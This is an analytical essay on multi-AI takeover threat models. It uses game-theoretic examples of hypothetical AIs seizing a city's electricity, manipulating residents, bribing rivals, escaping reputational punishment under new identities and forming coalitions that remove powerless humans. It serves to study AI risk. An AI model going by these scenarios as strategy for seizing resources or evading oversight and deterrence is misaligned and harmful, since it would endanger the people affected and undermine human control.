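- Every AI has dealt with humans, because humans built, trained and used it.
- The record is older than any agreement among the AIs, and much of it is public.
- Some harms have a clear line. Either A cut off the city's electricity or it didn't.

The age of the record matters most at the start, when the AIs have little history with one another to help them choose partners. Experience with humans may not remain common to all AIs, since those built by other AIs might never deal with a human. Some of the record is also private, because AI companies hold many of the logs and a rival system may have no access to them.

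The treatment of humans would not need to be a perfect test for AIs to choose it. According to the Paris essay, when players in a matching game can see that one option is slightly more likely to be chosen than the others, they all move towards it, which makes it much more likely. But AIs could instead choose a simpler test that doesn't involve humans, such as whether an AI keeps its agreements with other AIs.

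Unclear cases would be a serious weakness. For C to shun A, it must notice the harm and count it as a breach. If B thinks there is a 90% chance that C noticed and, if so, a 90% chance that C counts the harm as a breach, the chance that C will shun A is 81%, and B shuns A too. If both figures are 80%, the chance falls to 64%, and B deals with A. A can therefore avoid punishment by keeping to the kinds of harm about which its rivals are this unsure.

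### One law for humans and AIs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a way to make the line clearer. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argues that people worry too much about whether AIs will share their values. Trade, contracts, law and treaties already help humans live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. Hanson recommends that humans and AIs keep the peace with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves, or similar ones, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. He also recommends that they live intermingled, so that many alliances would include both.

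Under such a law, B would no longer have to guess whether C thinks humans count. If A broke its contract to supply the city, it would commit the same offence as if it broke a contract with C. Hanson's later *Chalmers Reply #2* mainly emphasizes retirement and bequest contracts, which older generations use to save for their later years and to pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He expects our descendants to hesitate before violating an entrenched practice that their own society depends on, though he accepts that this will not work in every scenario.

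A shared law would deal well with outright seizure, but it would do much less about slow displacement, in which humans lose what they need without anyone taking it from them. Hanson gives the example of horses, most of which could no longer earn their keep once cars replaced them. He thinks humans could avoid this because they can own property, and modest savings at past interest rates would support many descendants.

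That depends on the price of electricity. Suppose the city has savings of 100 that earn 5% a year, and it spends 3 a year on electricity at first. If the price rises by no more than 2% a year, the savings last for ever. If demand from AIs pushes the price up by 10% a year, the savings run out after about 21 years. B and C have probably been bidding up the price themselves during that time, but nobody has broken a contract, and there is no particular day on which B and C could have agreed to act.

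Lawful eviction is a harder case still, because the AIs would clearly break no law. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise everyone who already needed oxygen for the rest of their lives, and newcomers would pay the market price. Ten billion humans would have about one vote in 10,000. The same reader suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth, which would defeat Hanson's plan for savings even if nobody stole anything.

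In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use the law as well as be subject to it. Agents that run a start-up, for example, might buy data under contract, license patents and sue a supplier that failed to deliver, although today they have no legal standing to sue. AIs that depend on contracts have some reason to want courts that enforce them, which supports Hanson's proposal.

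But Kolt also expects AIs to write, interpret and enforce the law, and an AI with influence over the rules that bind it could loosen them. The constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models is already a mild example of such influence, since it credits several Claude models as contributors. Kolt warns that AIs might change rules faster than humans could learn them, or set standards of care that no human could meet.

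Such a standard could apply equally to everyone, and the city could still lose its power supply. A law might require every grid owner to block attacks that only an AI could detect, or forfeit the grid. The city would fail to comply, and A could buy the grid at auction. Equal treatment therefore protects humans only if they can comply with the rules, and they would probably also need a say in writing them.

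Kolt also observes that developers are likely to build most agents on a few underlying models, so the agents' legal judgments may be highly correlated. If B and C shared a model in the shunning game, B could use its own verdict on the city to predict C's. This would make them more likely to agree, but not necessarily in the city's favour. If the model treated the auction as lawful, both would keep dealing with A, each correctly expecting the other to do the same.

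### Harm that people agree to or order

Suppose A spends a year persuading the city's residents to sell it their grid for less than a new one would cost. C can read the contract, but it can't see the thousands of private conversations behind it. Even if it could, A may have misled people using only true statements, and C might regard that as hard bargaining. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that C learns of the campaign and a 60% chance that, if it does, it counts the campaign as a breach. B would then put the chance that C will shun A at only 30%.

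Requiring A to publish its conversations would solve part of this problem. C would almost certainly learn of the campaign, but the chance that it would shun A would still be no higher than 60%. Publication would also expose the residents' private affairs. And C's own work may well involve persuading people, so it has little reason to favour a strict definition of manipulation.

Harm ordered by other humans is difficult for a different reason. Suppose A works for a neighbouring city at war with this one, and its employers tell it to cut off this city's electricity. A must either harm humans by obeying or break an agreement with humans by refusing. B might see obedience as a sign that A is reliable while C sees it as a sign that it is dangerous, and then neither can predict what the other will do.

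They could agree on a narrower test that counts only broken promises to humans. It would be easier to apply, and a broken promise can be stronger evidence than other harms. But it would not protect the city at war unless A had promised the city something. It would also be easy to evade, because A could find or pay someone to order the attack, and B and C would then have to work out whose idea it had really been.

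### A coalition around humanity

B and C have so far been indifferent to humans. Jacob Cannell, replying online to the argument that mutually hostile AIs would ally against humans, called this scenario unlikely. He expects some AIs to be partly aligned, with goals that overlap somewhat with human ones. He wrote that these AIs would probably form a natural coalition, with partial alignment to humanity as "their centroid schelling point". A centroid is the centre of a set of points. If each AI's goals depart from human ones in a different direction, their overlap with human goals is what the AIs have in common, and they can gather around it. Cannell added that the misaligned AIs could respond by forming their own coalition, and he compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

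The shunning game suggests that a small amount of alignment could go a long way. Suppose an AI gains an extra v from refusing to deal with an offender against humans, whatever the other AI does. Shunning is then worth 3p + v, and the AI should shun if

p ≥ (2 − v)/3.

With v = 0.5, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If C's v is above 2, C shuns A even if it expects to be the only one doing so. If B knows this, B does better by shunning A too, even though it doesn't care about the city. One AI that is known to care enough about humans can therefore lead an indifferent AI to shun A as well.

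A misaligned AI can have the opposite effect. If C had a stake in A's project and lost more than 1 by shunning A, C would deal with A whatever B did. B would know that it would be shunning A alone, so it would deal with A too. With two rivals, one supporter of A can prevent a boycott. If there are ten rivals and six are enough to enforce a boycott, preventing it takes five supporters.

Another participant asked Cannell how often colonised peoples had benefited from playing rival colonisers against each other. He replied that he had not claimed they generally did, but that outcomes varied greatly. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and he thought the choice of colonial ally had probably mattered. But those peoples could fight, trade and guide an army through their territory, so a European power had something to gain from allying with them. The people of the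 city have nothing comparable to offer, so a coalition would include them only if its members already cared what happened to them.

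## Whether losing rivals' trust would deter an AI

Suppose some of A's rivals would stop dealing with it if it seized the city's power supply. A would still have to work out whether losing them would hurt it more than the seizure would help it.

### What A stands to lose

Call the gain from the seizure G, and assume for now that A receives it only once. There are N AIs in all, so A has N−1 rivals, and its dealings with each are worth v to it in every period. The rivals find out about the seizure with probability d. If they do, a fraction f of them stop dealing with A for good, starting in the next period. A payment of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is worth δ/(1−δ) today, so A leaves the city alone if

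d · f · (N−1) · v · δ/(1−δ) ≥ G.

With five AIs, v = 1, δ = 0.9, d = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 × 1 × 9 = 14.4, so A will pass up any seizure worth less than 14.4. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values at a time.

| Change | Expected loss to A |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| A tenth of the rivals break off on average, instead of half | 2.9 |
| A's discount factor is 0.5 | 1.6 |
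| The rivals are certain to find out | 18.0 |
| The rivals who break off return after five periods | 5.9 |

The discount factor matters most when the gain comes only once. A 1% fall in f reduces the expected loss by 1%, while a 1% fall in δ, from 0.9 to 0.891, reduces it by about 9%. But the fraction f is harder to predict. An AI with B's beliefs and terms broke off once it put the chance of betrayal above 40%, so if all four rivals were like B, a small change in their beliefs could move f from 0 to 1.

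A power supply is a lasting gain, and that makes A much harder to deter. In the earlier example, A gained 3 units in every period after allowing for the workers it lost. At a discount factor of 0.9 that is worth 3/(1−0.9), or 30, about twice the expected loss. Patience hardly helps in this case, because a patient AI values future electricity as highly as future trade. If g is the gain per period, the condition becomes

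d · f · (N−1) · v · δ ≥ g.

The left side is 1.44 with the original figures, and it could not exceed 1.6 however patient A was. Even if all four rivals stopped dealing with A, the left side would be only 2.88, and A would still take the power supply. To deter A, the rivals would have to be worth more to it as partners or be able to make it give the supply back.

The formula also assumes that A can't replace the partners it loses. If the two rivals that stay can make up three-quarters of the lost trade, the expected loss falls from 14.4 to 3.6. A might also get rid of its record. If it could return as a "new" system and get 60% of its old trade, its expected loss would be only 5.8. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes how sellers in online marketplaces can leave after bad ratings and come back under a new name, so no seller's prospects can be worse than a newcomer's.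 One remedy is to give all newcomers poor terms until they have proved themselves.

### An AI that expects to pull ahead

A may expect to need its rivals for only a short time. Suppose it thinks it has a 40% chance in each period of gaining a decisive lead, after which it could do without them. This chance lowers A's effective discount factor, just as the expectation of being replaced would. The factor falls to 0.54, and the expected loss falls from 14.4 to 1.9.

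A may care about the next century as much as ever, but its partners are useful to it only until it has the lead. Patience could even make the seizure more attractive. If the lead is worth 1,000 to A, and seizing the city's electricity raises A's chance of getting it by two percentage points, that alone adds 20 to G.

### Protecting oneself and punishing for others

B might stop dealing with A because it fears that A will betray it too. Nobody has to make B protect itself this way, since it expects to lose by continuing to deal with A.

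However, A may be able to regain B's cooperation with a small transfer. When B's estimate of the chance of betrayal rose to 40.6%, the deal was worth about −0.015 to B. If A gave B 0.02 in advance each period, B would deal with it again. A would then lose 0.02 per rival in each period instead of 1, and its expected loss would be only about 0.6 even if all four rivals had reacted. When 20% of AIs were discriminating types, B's estimate rose to 59.6% and the deal was worth −0.49, so A would have to transfer about half a unit. Rivals' self-protection therefore deters A strongly only when the seizure has greatly changed their beliefs.

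B might instead be sure that A is a discriminating type, and so a safe partner, but refuse to deal with it as a punishment for robbing the city. Suppose that B loses 1 per period by giving up this profitable trade, and that its refusal makes seizures in general less likely, which is worth 0.5 to each of the four rivals, including B. The four gain 2 between them, but B gains only 0.5 of that, so it would rather leave the punishing to others. B does better by trading with A even if everyone else refuses, unlike in the shunning game, where B preferred to join once it expected C to.

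Ozaki and Ihara call this the second-order free-rider problem in *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*. One possible solution is to punish those who fail to punish. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) tested this solution on people in the United Kingdom and India in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*. Two people played a prisoner's dilemma while one or more others watched, and the watchers could pay to punish the players. In some versions, the watchers could then pay to punish each other.

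When other watchers were present, each British watcher punished players who had betrayed a cooperator less often and less severely, although the total punishment was still larger. When watchers could also punish each other, they severely punished those who had let a betrayer off. This encouraged watchers to punish betrayers, and betraying a cooperator no longer left a player better off. In India, people punished less overall, and betrayal remained the better choice even when both kinds of punishment were available.

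The experiment is weak evidence about AIs. Everyone played once and anonymously, so a purely self-interested watcher would never have paid to punish anyone. Kamei and colleagues think the British watchers were conforming to a norm. B and C might have learned similar norms from human writing or training, but the protective argument is supposed to work even if they haven't.

The economic historian Avner Greif described how self-interest alone could support a boycott. He argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the medieval Mediterranean, refused as a group to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. An agent nobody else would hire had little left to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore preferred an agent with a clean record. In the same way, once C and the others had stopped dealing with A, A would have less reason to be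 honest with B, and B might stop dealing with A to protect itself. B has this reason only if it expects the others to keep refusing to deal with A.

The history behind this example is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, conclude that none of the cases cited as evidence shows that such a coalition existed. They say that the Maghribi traders used the courts to enforce their agreements, and that only some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders are a poor precedent for AIs that could rely only on a boycott.

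### What rivals would need to know

If A betrays B and never meets it again, B cannot retaliate. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members keep changing partners, because other members punish the offender. His two main results require very different amounts of information.

In the first, which Pei (2023) sets out in *Lecture 16*, each player knows only what has happened to it. The players form random pairs in every period and play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing who their partner is. Each cooperates until a partner betrays it, then betrays everyone it meets. Distrust spreads from player to player and eventually reaches the one that started it.

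For example, suppose there are four AIs, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the payoffs used earlier: 5 for betraying a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual betrayal. A betrays B and goes on betraying everyone. In the next period, A has a one-in-three chance of meeting B again, which leaves C and D still trusting each other. Otherwise A betrays one of them while B betrays the other, and nobody cooperates again. A's expected total is about 17.4, compared with 30 if it had always cooperated and 14 if all the others had learned of the betrayal at once. The slow spread of distrust therefore weakens the deterrent only a little.

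This kind of enforcement is fragile. A player that has just been betrayed may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Kandori's strategy overcomes this if a player loses enough by cooperating with a betrayer, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. A single mistake also ends all cooperation. In 1994 Glenn Ellison dealt with both problems through occasional amnesties, after which everyone starts cooperating again.

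Amnesties do not help against players that always betray. Wolitzky reports that if each player has even a small fixed chance of being this type, cooperation among anonymous players collapses once the population is large enough. The same can happen when players recognise each other but each pair rarely meets. Gossip can restore cooperation, because a player can then learn about others from everyone it meets. Five AIs would need gossip less, because, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation*, exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. A world with millions of AI agents would be more like Wolitzky's large population.

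Kandori's first result gives the city no protection, because distrust starts to spread only when one of the players suffers a betrayal.

His second result is more promising. Each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by fixed rules. Suppose an AI loses its good standing if it harms humans or deals with an AI in bad standing, and AIs in good standing deal only with each other. After A robs the city, B could earn 1 per period by trading with A, but it would lose 3 per period from its other three partners. B therefore refuses, and so do the others, which solves the free-rider problem even if none of them cares about the city.

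To run such a system, the AIs would have to know who had harmed humans, who had dealt with whom and why an AI had refused a partner. According to *Reputation based cooperation*, evolutionary models suggest that reputations are stable only if people take this context into account. C might conclude that B was unreliable if it saw B refuse to trade with A but didn't know what A had done.

The AIs would also need to report honestly. Wolitzky notes that cheated eBay buyers could hesitate to give a seller a bad rating because the seller might give them one in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving bad ratings for buyers. B might likewise keep quiet about A's harm to the city if A could damage B's reputation in return, and the people of the city might have no way to report the harm themselves.

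But the labels don't have to refer to humans. Kandori showed that labels can sustain any outcome that benefits all the players. That includes an outcome in which the AIs punish only harm to one another.

### How much parity is enough

Under parity, no AI is strong enough to defy all the others together, or any law they uphold, but A could be much weaker than that and still be hard to stop.

Suppose A faces four rivals of equal strength, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of joining an effort to restrain it. The effort succeeds if the rivals who join are together stronger than A.

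| A's share of total strength | Each rival's share | Rivals needed | Chance that enough join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2 of 4 | 97% |
| 40% | 15% | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 46% | 13.5% | 4 of 4 | 41% |

All three rows meet the definition of parity. In the last row, A survives if even one rival stays neutral, so A needs to bribe only one.

Parity also has to last long enough for the lost trade to outweigh the one-off gain. With the original figures, A can expect to lose 1.4 if it will need its rivals for one more period, 2.7 for two, 5.9 for five and 9.4 for ten. It would therefore pass up a one-off gain of 5 only if it expected to depend on them for at least five more periods.

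If everyone knew exactly when A would pull ahead, trust might break down well before then, as it does in Cole and Kehoe's model once the workers know that a government is not honest. As B withdrew, A would have less and less to lose by robbing the city. Uncertainty about the date would help keep A and B trading.

### Whether one AI could suddenly pull ahead

How long parity lasts depends partly on how fast AIs can improve themselves. Guive Assadi accepts that his case for property rights would fail if a single AI quickly outgrew everyone else, because no other agents would be left to learn from what it did. He thinks such a sudden takeoff is unlikely.

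His case relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of AIs that do research on AI software. Its main parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until it meets some other limit, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. For example, say AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of total effort takes a year. If r = 2, efficiency quadruples in that year. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the AIs do it four times as fast, so it takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If r = 0.5, efficiency rises by only about 41% in the first year, and the next doubling takes about 17 months.

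Assadi considers the available estimates of r extremely noisy. He most trusts the lowest one, which comes from work on the chess program Stockfish. Estimates for other technologies with reliable measurements, such as soybean yields, are usually below 1, although those for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 for AI.

He then lowers the chance of a software explosion to between 5% and 10%. Past AI progress came with more and more chips and data, but in an explosion the number of chips would be nearly fixed and the AIs would have to produce all their data themselves. He says they might discover new facts about chess that way, but not about geography.

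The last step seems too large. To lower the probability from 50% to between 5% and 10%, fixed supplies of chips and data would have to prevent at least 80% of the explosions otherwise expected, and Assadi does not measure their effect. AIs can also test computer code and check mathematical proofs without gathering data from the outside world, and these skills may matter more than geography for improving software. The semiconductor estimates add to the doubt because they show that returns to research can stay high in at least one technology close to computing. None of this proves that an explosion is likely, but 5% to 10% looks more like a personal judgement than a result of the model.

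Assadi also argues that AIs will enter the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. An AI may surpass nearly everyone at competitive programming and still be poor at some ordinary tasks, so there may be no single moment when it stops needing others. He was writing around the start of 2026, and particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. But his argument depends only on some skills continuing to lag behind others, and on the AI having to get those skills from somebody else.

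Parity could also end without an explosion, since a company that bought most of the world's chips could pull ahead slowly, with r below 1 throughout. But faster progress makes any given delay more serious. An AI three months behind the leader has about 92% of the leader's efficiency if efficiency doubles every two years, and one-eighth if it doubles every month.

### A race between attack and defence

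Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single AI or several will end up shaping the future, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, an attack permanently disables any AI that has not yet prepared a defence. The outcome depends on how long the leader needs to attack, how long the follower needs to defend itself and how far the follower lags behind. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

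Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the follower is 15 days behind. The follower's defence is ready on day 18, well before the attack. If the follower were 60 days behind and the attack took only 6 days to prepare, the defence would be too late.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as random quantities. With averages of 30, 3 and 15 days, and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3 days, the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the average lag grew from 15 days to 27 and nothing else changed, the chance would be 50%, so a 12-day increase could give one of two AIs that had seemed safely matched an even chance of eliminating the other.

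Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side finds just one, they will probably find different ones. With enough investment, the defender may find and repair nearly all the weaknesses.

The leader might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 30 and a failed attack at 20. It attacks if its chance of victory exceeds (30−20)/(100−20), or 12.5%. If the other AIs would refuse to trade with it after a failed attack, and this lowered the value of failure to −40, it would need a chance above 50%. Loss of trust can therefore deter a leader that is unsure of winning, but it harms the leader only if the attack fails, since a victorious AI has no rivals left to refuse it trade. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's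 illustrations, the leader's chance of victory is at least 92%. With the same values for victory and peace, failure would have to be worth less than −775 to deter it.

Having more rivals makes an attack less attractive. If A had an independent 90% chance of defeating each of four rivals, it would have only a 66% chance of defeating them all, and perhaps less because it would have to divide its resources. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader also has more reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing to attack.

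For these reasons, a world of several AIs may last longer if there are many of them and none is sure of its position. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humans would be safer in such a world than under a single AI, mainly because some AIs might share human values or need humans in a coalition. They acknowledge that prolonged fighting among the AIs could kill humans as bystanders. Even without fighting, B's defence against A protects the city only if B extends it to the city.

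### Why similar scores are not parity

People often compare AI models by their average scores on standard tests, but these scores are weak evidence of whether the models could restrain one another. Even if several developers' best models had nearly the same score, they would not necessarily be equals.

A score measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, but the model's power also depends on how many copies can run and what they control. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and one developer owns 60% of the chips. If strength is proportional to the number of copies, that developer's model is stronger than the other four combined.

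An average score can also hide an advantage that matters in a conflict. If A is better than B at finding weaknesses in software but worse at writing essays, they may get the same score, but A could have a much shorter attack time. Scores for released products may be out of date too, because a developer can keep a stronger model for its own use. A lag of a few weeks might decide the race without anyone outside the company knowing about it.

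Also, not every product is a separate agent. Ten companies may sell assistants built on the same two models, and copies of one model may judge each other's conduct poorly if they share its faults. Counting all ten as rivals would make N far too large in the deterrence condition.

Even two models from different developers are not independent in the way that B and C are. B can cut off A because B controls its own computing power and chooses its own partners. If a company decides which other systems its model may deal with, and can retrain or replace the model, then the company determines f. The company might punish another developer's model for harming people because of public pressure, the law or its own values, but those reasons could no longer apply once the company's model was free to choose for itself.

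## The fear of being the next target

The fear of losing its rivals' trust can deter A from seizing the city only if some of those rivals don't take part. If A, B and C take the city together and divide what its people own, none of them has betrayed another AI, and no other AI is left to refuse to trade with them.

The three AIs might still hold back because one seizure would set a precedent, making everyone think further seizures were more likely. Once they had robbed the humans, A would have to wonder whether B and C would rob it next, even if neither had ever broken an agreement with an AI.

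### Short people, retirees and Alaska

Robin Hanson makes this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about uploads, human minds copied onto computers. He asks what would stop uploads from taking over by force, and compares them with short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight. Short people hold back partly because they know blond people might be killed next week, and nobody could say where the killing would end. A footnote extends the reasoning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

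Hanson's other reason is that short people have tall friends. He observes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore recommended integration for uploads, and later for AIs.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson restates the argument with retirees as the possible victims. He adds that a majority would have to go to great trouble to agree on robbing a minority, so the victims must own enough to justify the effort. The first successful robbery would make the next one easier to organise, giving everyone more to fear. Well-integrated victims would also hear of the plan early, and could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest somebody else to rob.

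The first successful seizure matters because joining one, like joining a boycott, is dangerous unless enough others join too. An AI that needed at least a two-thirds chance of the others joining before it would join might put that chance at 30% before any seizure had happened and at 70% after one had succeeded. It would also know that the others had raised their estimates.

Assadi's comparison with Alaska applies the same reasoning to property. He puts Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they are deterred mainly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property and ruin the economy. If the other states owned $150 trillion, for example,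 taking Alaska's wealth would make them about 0.7% richer, and a 1% fall in the value of what they already owned would more than cancel the gain.

His other example is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and accepted discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. The case supports the claim that a seizure may go further than its supporters expect. It gives less reason to expect that fear of this would deter a seizure, since Niemöller saw the danger only after the persecution had begun. Being well integrated also did not protect German Jews.

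All these examples come from societies in which people have some sympathy for one another. Most people would refuse to rob retirees even if they knew it would have no consequences for them, so the safety of retirees is little evidence of how much the fear of setting a precedent protects people. A better test would be how societies treat people whom the majority would happily rob, and those people have fared much worse.

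Assadi replies that property is secure more because of coordination than because of innate human values. Hunter-gatherers often made a successful hunter hand over his catch, and sometimes ambushed and murdered one who wasn't generous enough. He says no such group has tolerated as much inequality as every large modern society does. This is good evidence that respect for large fortunes isn't instinctive. But modern property rights could still depend on sympathy as well as coordination, and AIs might coordinate without sympathy.

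### What the loot is worth and what it puts at risk

A first seizure may raise the chance that an AI later loses its own holdings. Precedent deters the AI if that increase, multiplied by the size of its holdings, exceeds its share of the loot.

Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and n AIs own the rest equally. Each AI owns (1−h)/n and would get h/n of the loot. If p is the added risk, precedent deters when

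p · (1−h)/n > h/n, or p > h/(1−h).

The number of AIs cancels out, because adding more shrinks each one's holdings and share of the loot in the same proportion. The table uses four AIs.

| Humans' share of wealth | Each AI's gain | Each AI's own holdings | Added risk needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 24.75% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 11% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 43% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
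| 60% | 15% | 10% | No risk is enough |

A slight fear of being the next target is enough to stop the AIs from taking humans' property when humans own 1% of everything. If humans own 60%, each AI gains 15% of everything by helping to take it and risks the 10% it already owns, so it would join in even if it were certain to lose that 10% later.

The last row assumes that an AI can keep the loot whatever happens afterwards, perhaps by spending it at once. If a later seizure would take the loot as well, the AI would risk 25% to gain 15%, and an added risk above 60% would deter it. In general, the AI is deterred when p > h. This protects humans slightly better, but they are still safest when they own very little.

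The protection is therefore weakest while humans still own most things, which is probably how a world with powerful AIs would begin. Humans own the companies, land and data centres today, and the law does not let an AI own anything. An AI without property has nothing to lose from a precedent for seizing property. Assadi wants to give AIs property rights partly for this reason, and he expects AIs to have more to lose from a revolt as their savings grow.

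Humans might be able to defend themselves during this early period, and then they would not need fear of a precedent to protect them. They would be in danger if power passed to the AIs faster than wealth did. Suppose AIs already run the power stations, factories and armies while humans hold 60% of the shares. Humans could no longer win a fight, and fear of setting a precedent would not deter the AIs. If the AIs had earned enough by then to bring the human share down to 20%, an added 25% risk of becoming the next target would deter them.

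Taking only part of what humans own wouldn't by itself change whether the condition holds. If AIs took a tenth of human wealth, and the precedent exposed each of them to losing a tenth of its own, both sides of the condition would shrink by the same factor. But a tax on idle owners might frighten an AI much less than a massacre would, because every government levies taxes. Humans could lose most of their wealth through a series of such taxes, none large enough to alarm B.

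The condition also leaves out what the AIs could gain from a later seizure. Once the humans' 1% is gone, four equal AIs own 25% each. If three of them then rob the fourth, the victim loses its 25% and the others gain about 8.3% each. An AI that is equally likely to be any of the four therefore neither gains nor loses on average.

So fear of being next should not deter an AI that cares only about its average wealth, unless seizures destroy something or it is more likely than the others to be the victim. Suppose each seizure destroys a fifth of what the AIs take. Robbing the humans then brings each AI 0.2%, and a second seizure costs each AI about 1.25% on average. The precedent would deter them only if robbing the humans made a second seizure at least 16 percentage points more likely. The simple condition required an increase of only about 4 points, or 1 point for each AI.

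An AI that values survival above growth would be easier to deter, because losing everything would hurt it much more than gaining a third more wealth would help it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value each extra unit of wealth about equally, which would make it willing to gamble.

### Who would be next

The fear that anyone might be next is less persuasive if the AIs can work out who it would be. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a group whose members can remove each other. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same again. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop. Those who remain at the end share the resources in proportion to their power, so each member most wants to survive, and after that wants the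 remaining group to have as little total power as possible.

A winning subgroup is useful to its members only if it won't itself break up, so they should look for a self-enforcing coalition. This is a winning group that contains no smaller stable group able to overthrow it. The model predicts that the weakest self-enforcing coalition will form. If none is smaller than the whole group, it predicts that nobody will be removed.

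If three AIs, A, B and C, have power 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third, since even the weakest pair has 7 of the 12 units. But the stronger member of the pair could then remove the weaker one. If A helped B remove C, B would remove A next. The weaker member of every pair faces the same danger, so it has reason not to join, and all three survive.

Fear of being the next target keeps these AIs together. It can even protect the weak against the strong. If a fourth AI with power 10 joined them, the other three combined would be stronger than it, and they could safely remove it because they would be stable without it.

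If we add humans with power 0.1 to the three AIs, the AIs have 12 of the 12.1 units and form a self-enforcing coalition. They remove the humans and then stop, because each AI still needs both of the others for its own safety. Every AI can foresee this, so the fear that protects the AIs from one another does not protect the humans.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The humans count as negligible if their power is smaller than that of any AI and smaller than the gap in power between any two groups of AIs that have no member in common. If the humans are negligible and no two such groups are exactly equal in power, no self-enforcing coalition that includes an AI can include the humans.

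The proof covers any group made up of the humans and some AIs. If those AIs would be stable by themselves, they can remove the humans, whom they outweigh. If they would not be stable, some smaller, stable group of them outweighs the remaining AIs. The humans have less power than the difference between these two groups of AIs, so the smaller group can also outweigh and remove the remaining AIs and the humans together. In both cases a smaller stable group can overthrow the original group, so the original group is not self-enforcing.

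The proof still works if billions of people count as separate players, provided their combined power is negligible. Requiring a larger majority, such as two-thirds, would change only how little power counts as negligible. Requiring unanimity would protect the humans, but only because it would give them a veto.

Humans with more power can be in a very different position. Suppose two AIs have power 5 and 4, and humans have 2. The weaker AI refuses to help remove the humans, because the stronger AI would then remove it. The humans refuse to help either AI remove the other, because the remaining AI would then remove them. All three survive. The stronger AI has more power than the weaker AI, but less than the weaker AI and the humans combined. This makes the humans pivotal, meaning that their power decides who wins.

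Humans might be pivotal with about 1% of all power, rather than a fifth, if the AIs were almost equally powerful. If three AIs had power 4, 4.1 and 4.2, humans with power 0.15 would no longer be negligible, because their power would exceed the smallest gap between the AIs. The humans and the AI with power 4 could together outweigh the one with 4.1, so these three would be stable as a group. They would also be weaker than the three AIs together, and the model predicts that they would unite and remove the strongest AI.

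Relying on this would be unwise. Nobody could measure the power of rival AIs to within 1%. The humans would also need something that could affect the outcome of a fight, such as control of the switches at a data centre, and the people of the city have nothing like that.

In the first example, the AIs also gain very little by removing the humans. The AI with power 3 gets 24.8% of the resources (3/12.1) if the humans stay and 25% if they are removed. It still removes them because the model assumes that removal takes almost no effort or resources, that each player's power is permanently fixed and known to everyone, and that the total resources stay the same however many players are removed. The precedent argument can show that humans would be protected only if at least one of these assumptions is dropped. For example, coordinating could take effort, insecure property could harm the economy,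 or the players could be uncertain about who will be strong later.

### The cost of organising a seizure

If removing the humans would raise an AI's share by only 0.2 percentage points, any cost greater than that will stop it. Hanson makes this point about victims who own too little to be worth robbing, and it could protect poor humans even if AIs didn't fear setting a precedent. It protects rich humans much less, because the gain from robbing them grows with what they own, while the cost of a plot depends mainly on who has to agree to it.

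The risk of plotting also depends on how many AIs the plot needs. An AI that proposes breaking the law may be reported by the first AI it approaches. If each AI keeps the secret with probability 0.9, a plotter that needs three others has a 73% chance of reaching them all without exposure. If it needs a hundred others, the chance is about 0.003%. The need for secrecy would therefore be a serious obstacle in a world with many independent AIs but a minor one in a world with four.

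Assadi doubts that rational AIs would coordinate as if they were a single agent. In bargaining theory, even rational parties face two obstacles. One party may be unable to prove what it can do without giving away an advantage, and both may be unable to commit to what they will do later. He considers treaty bots, AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it, but notes that one party could hide a back door in the bot.

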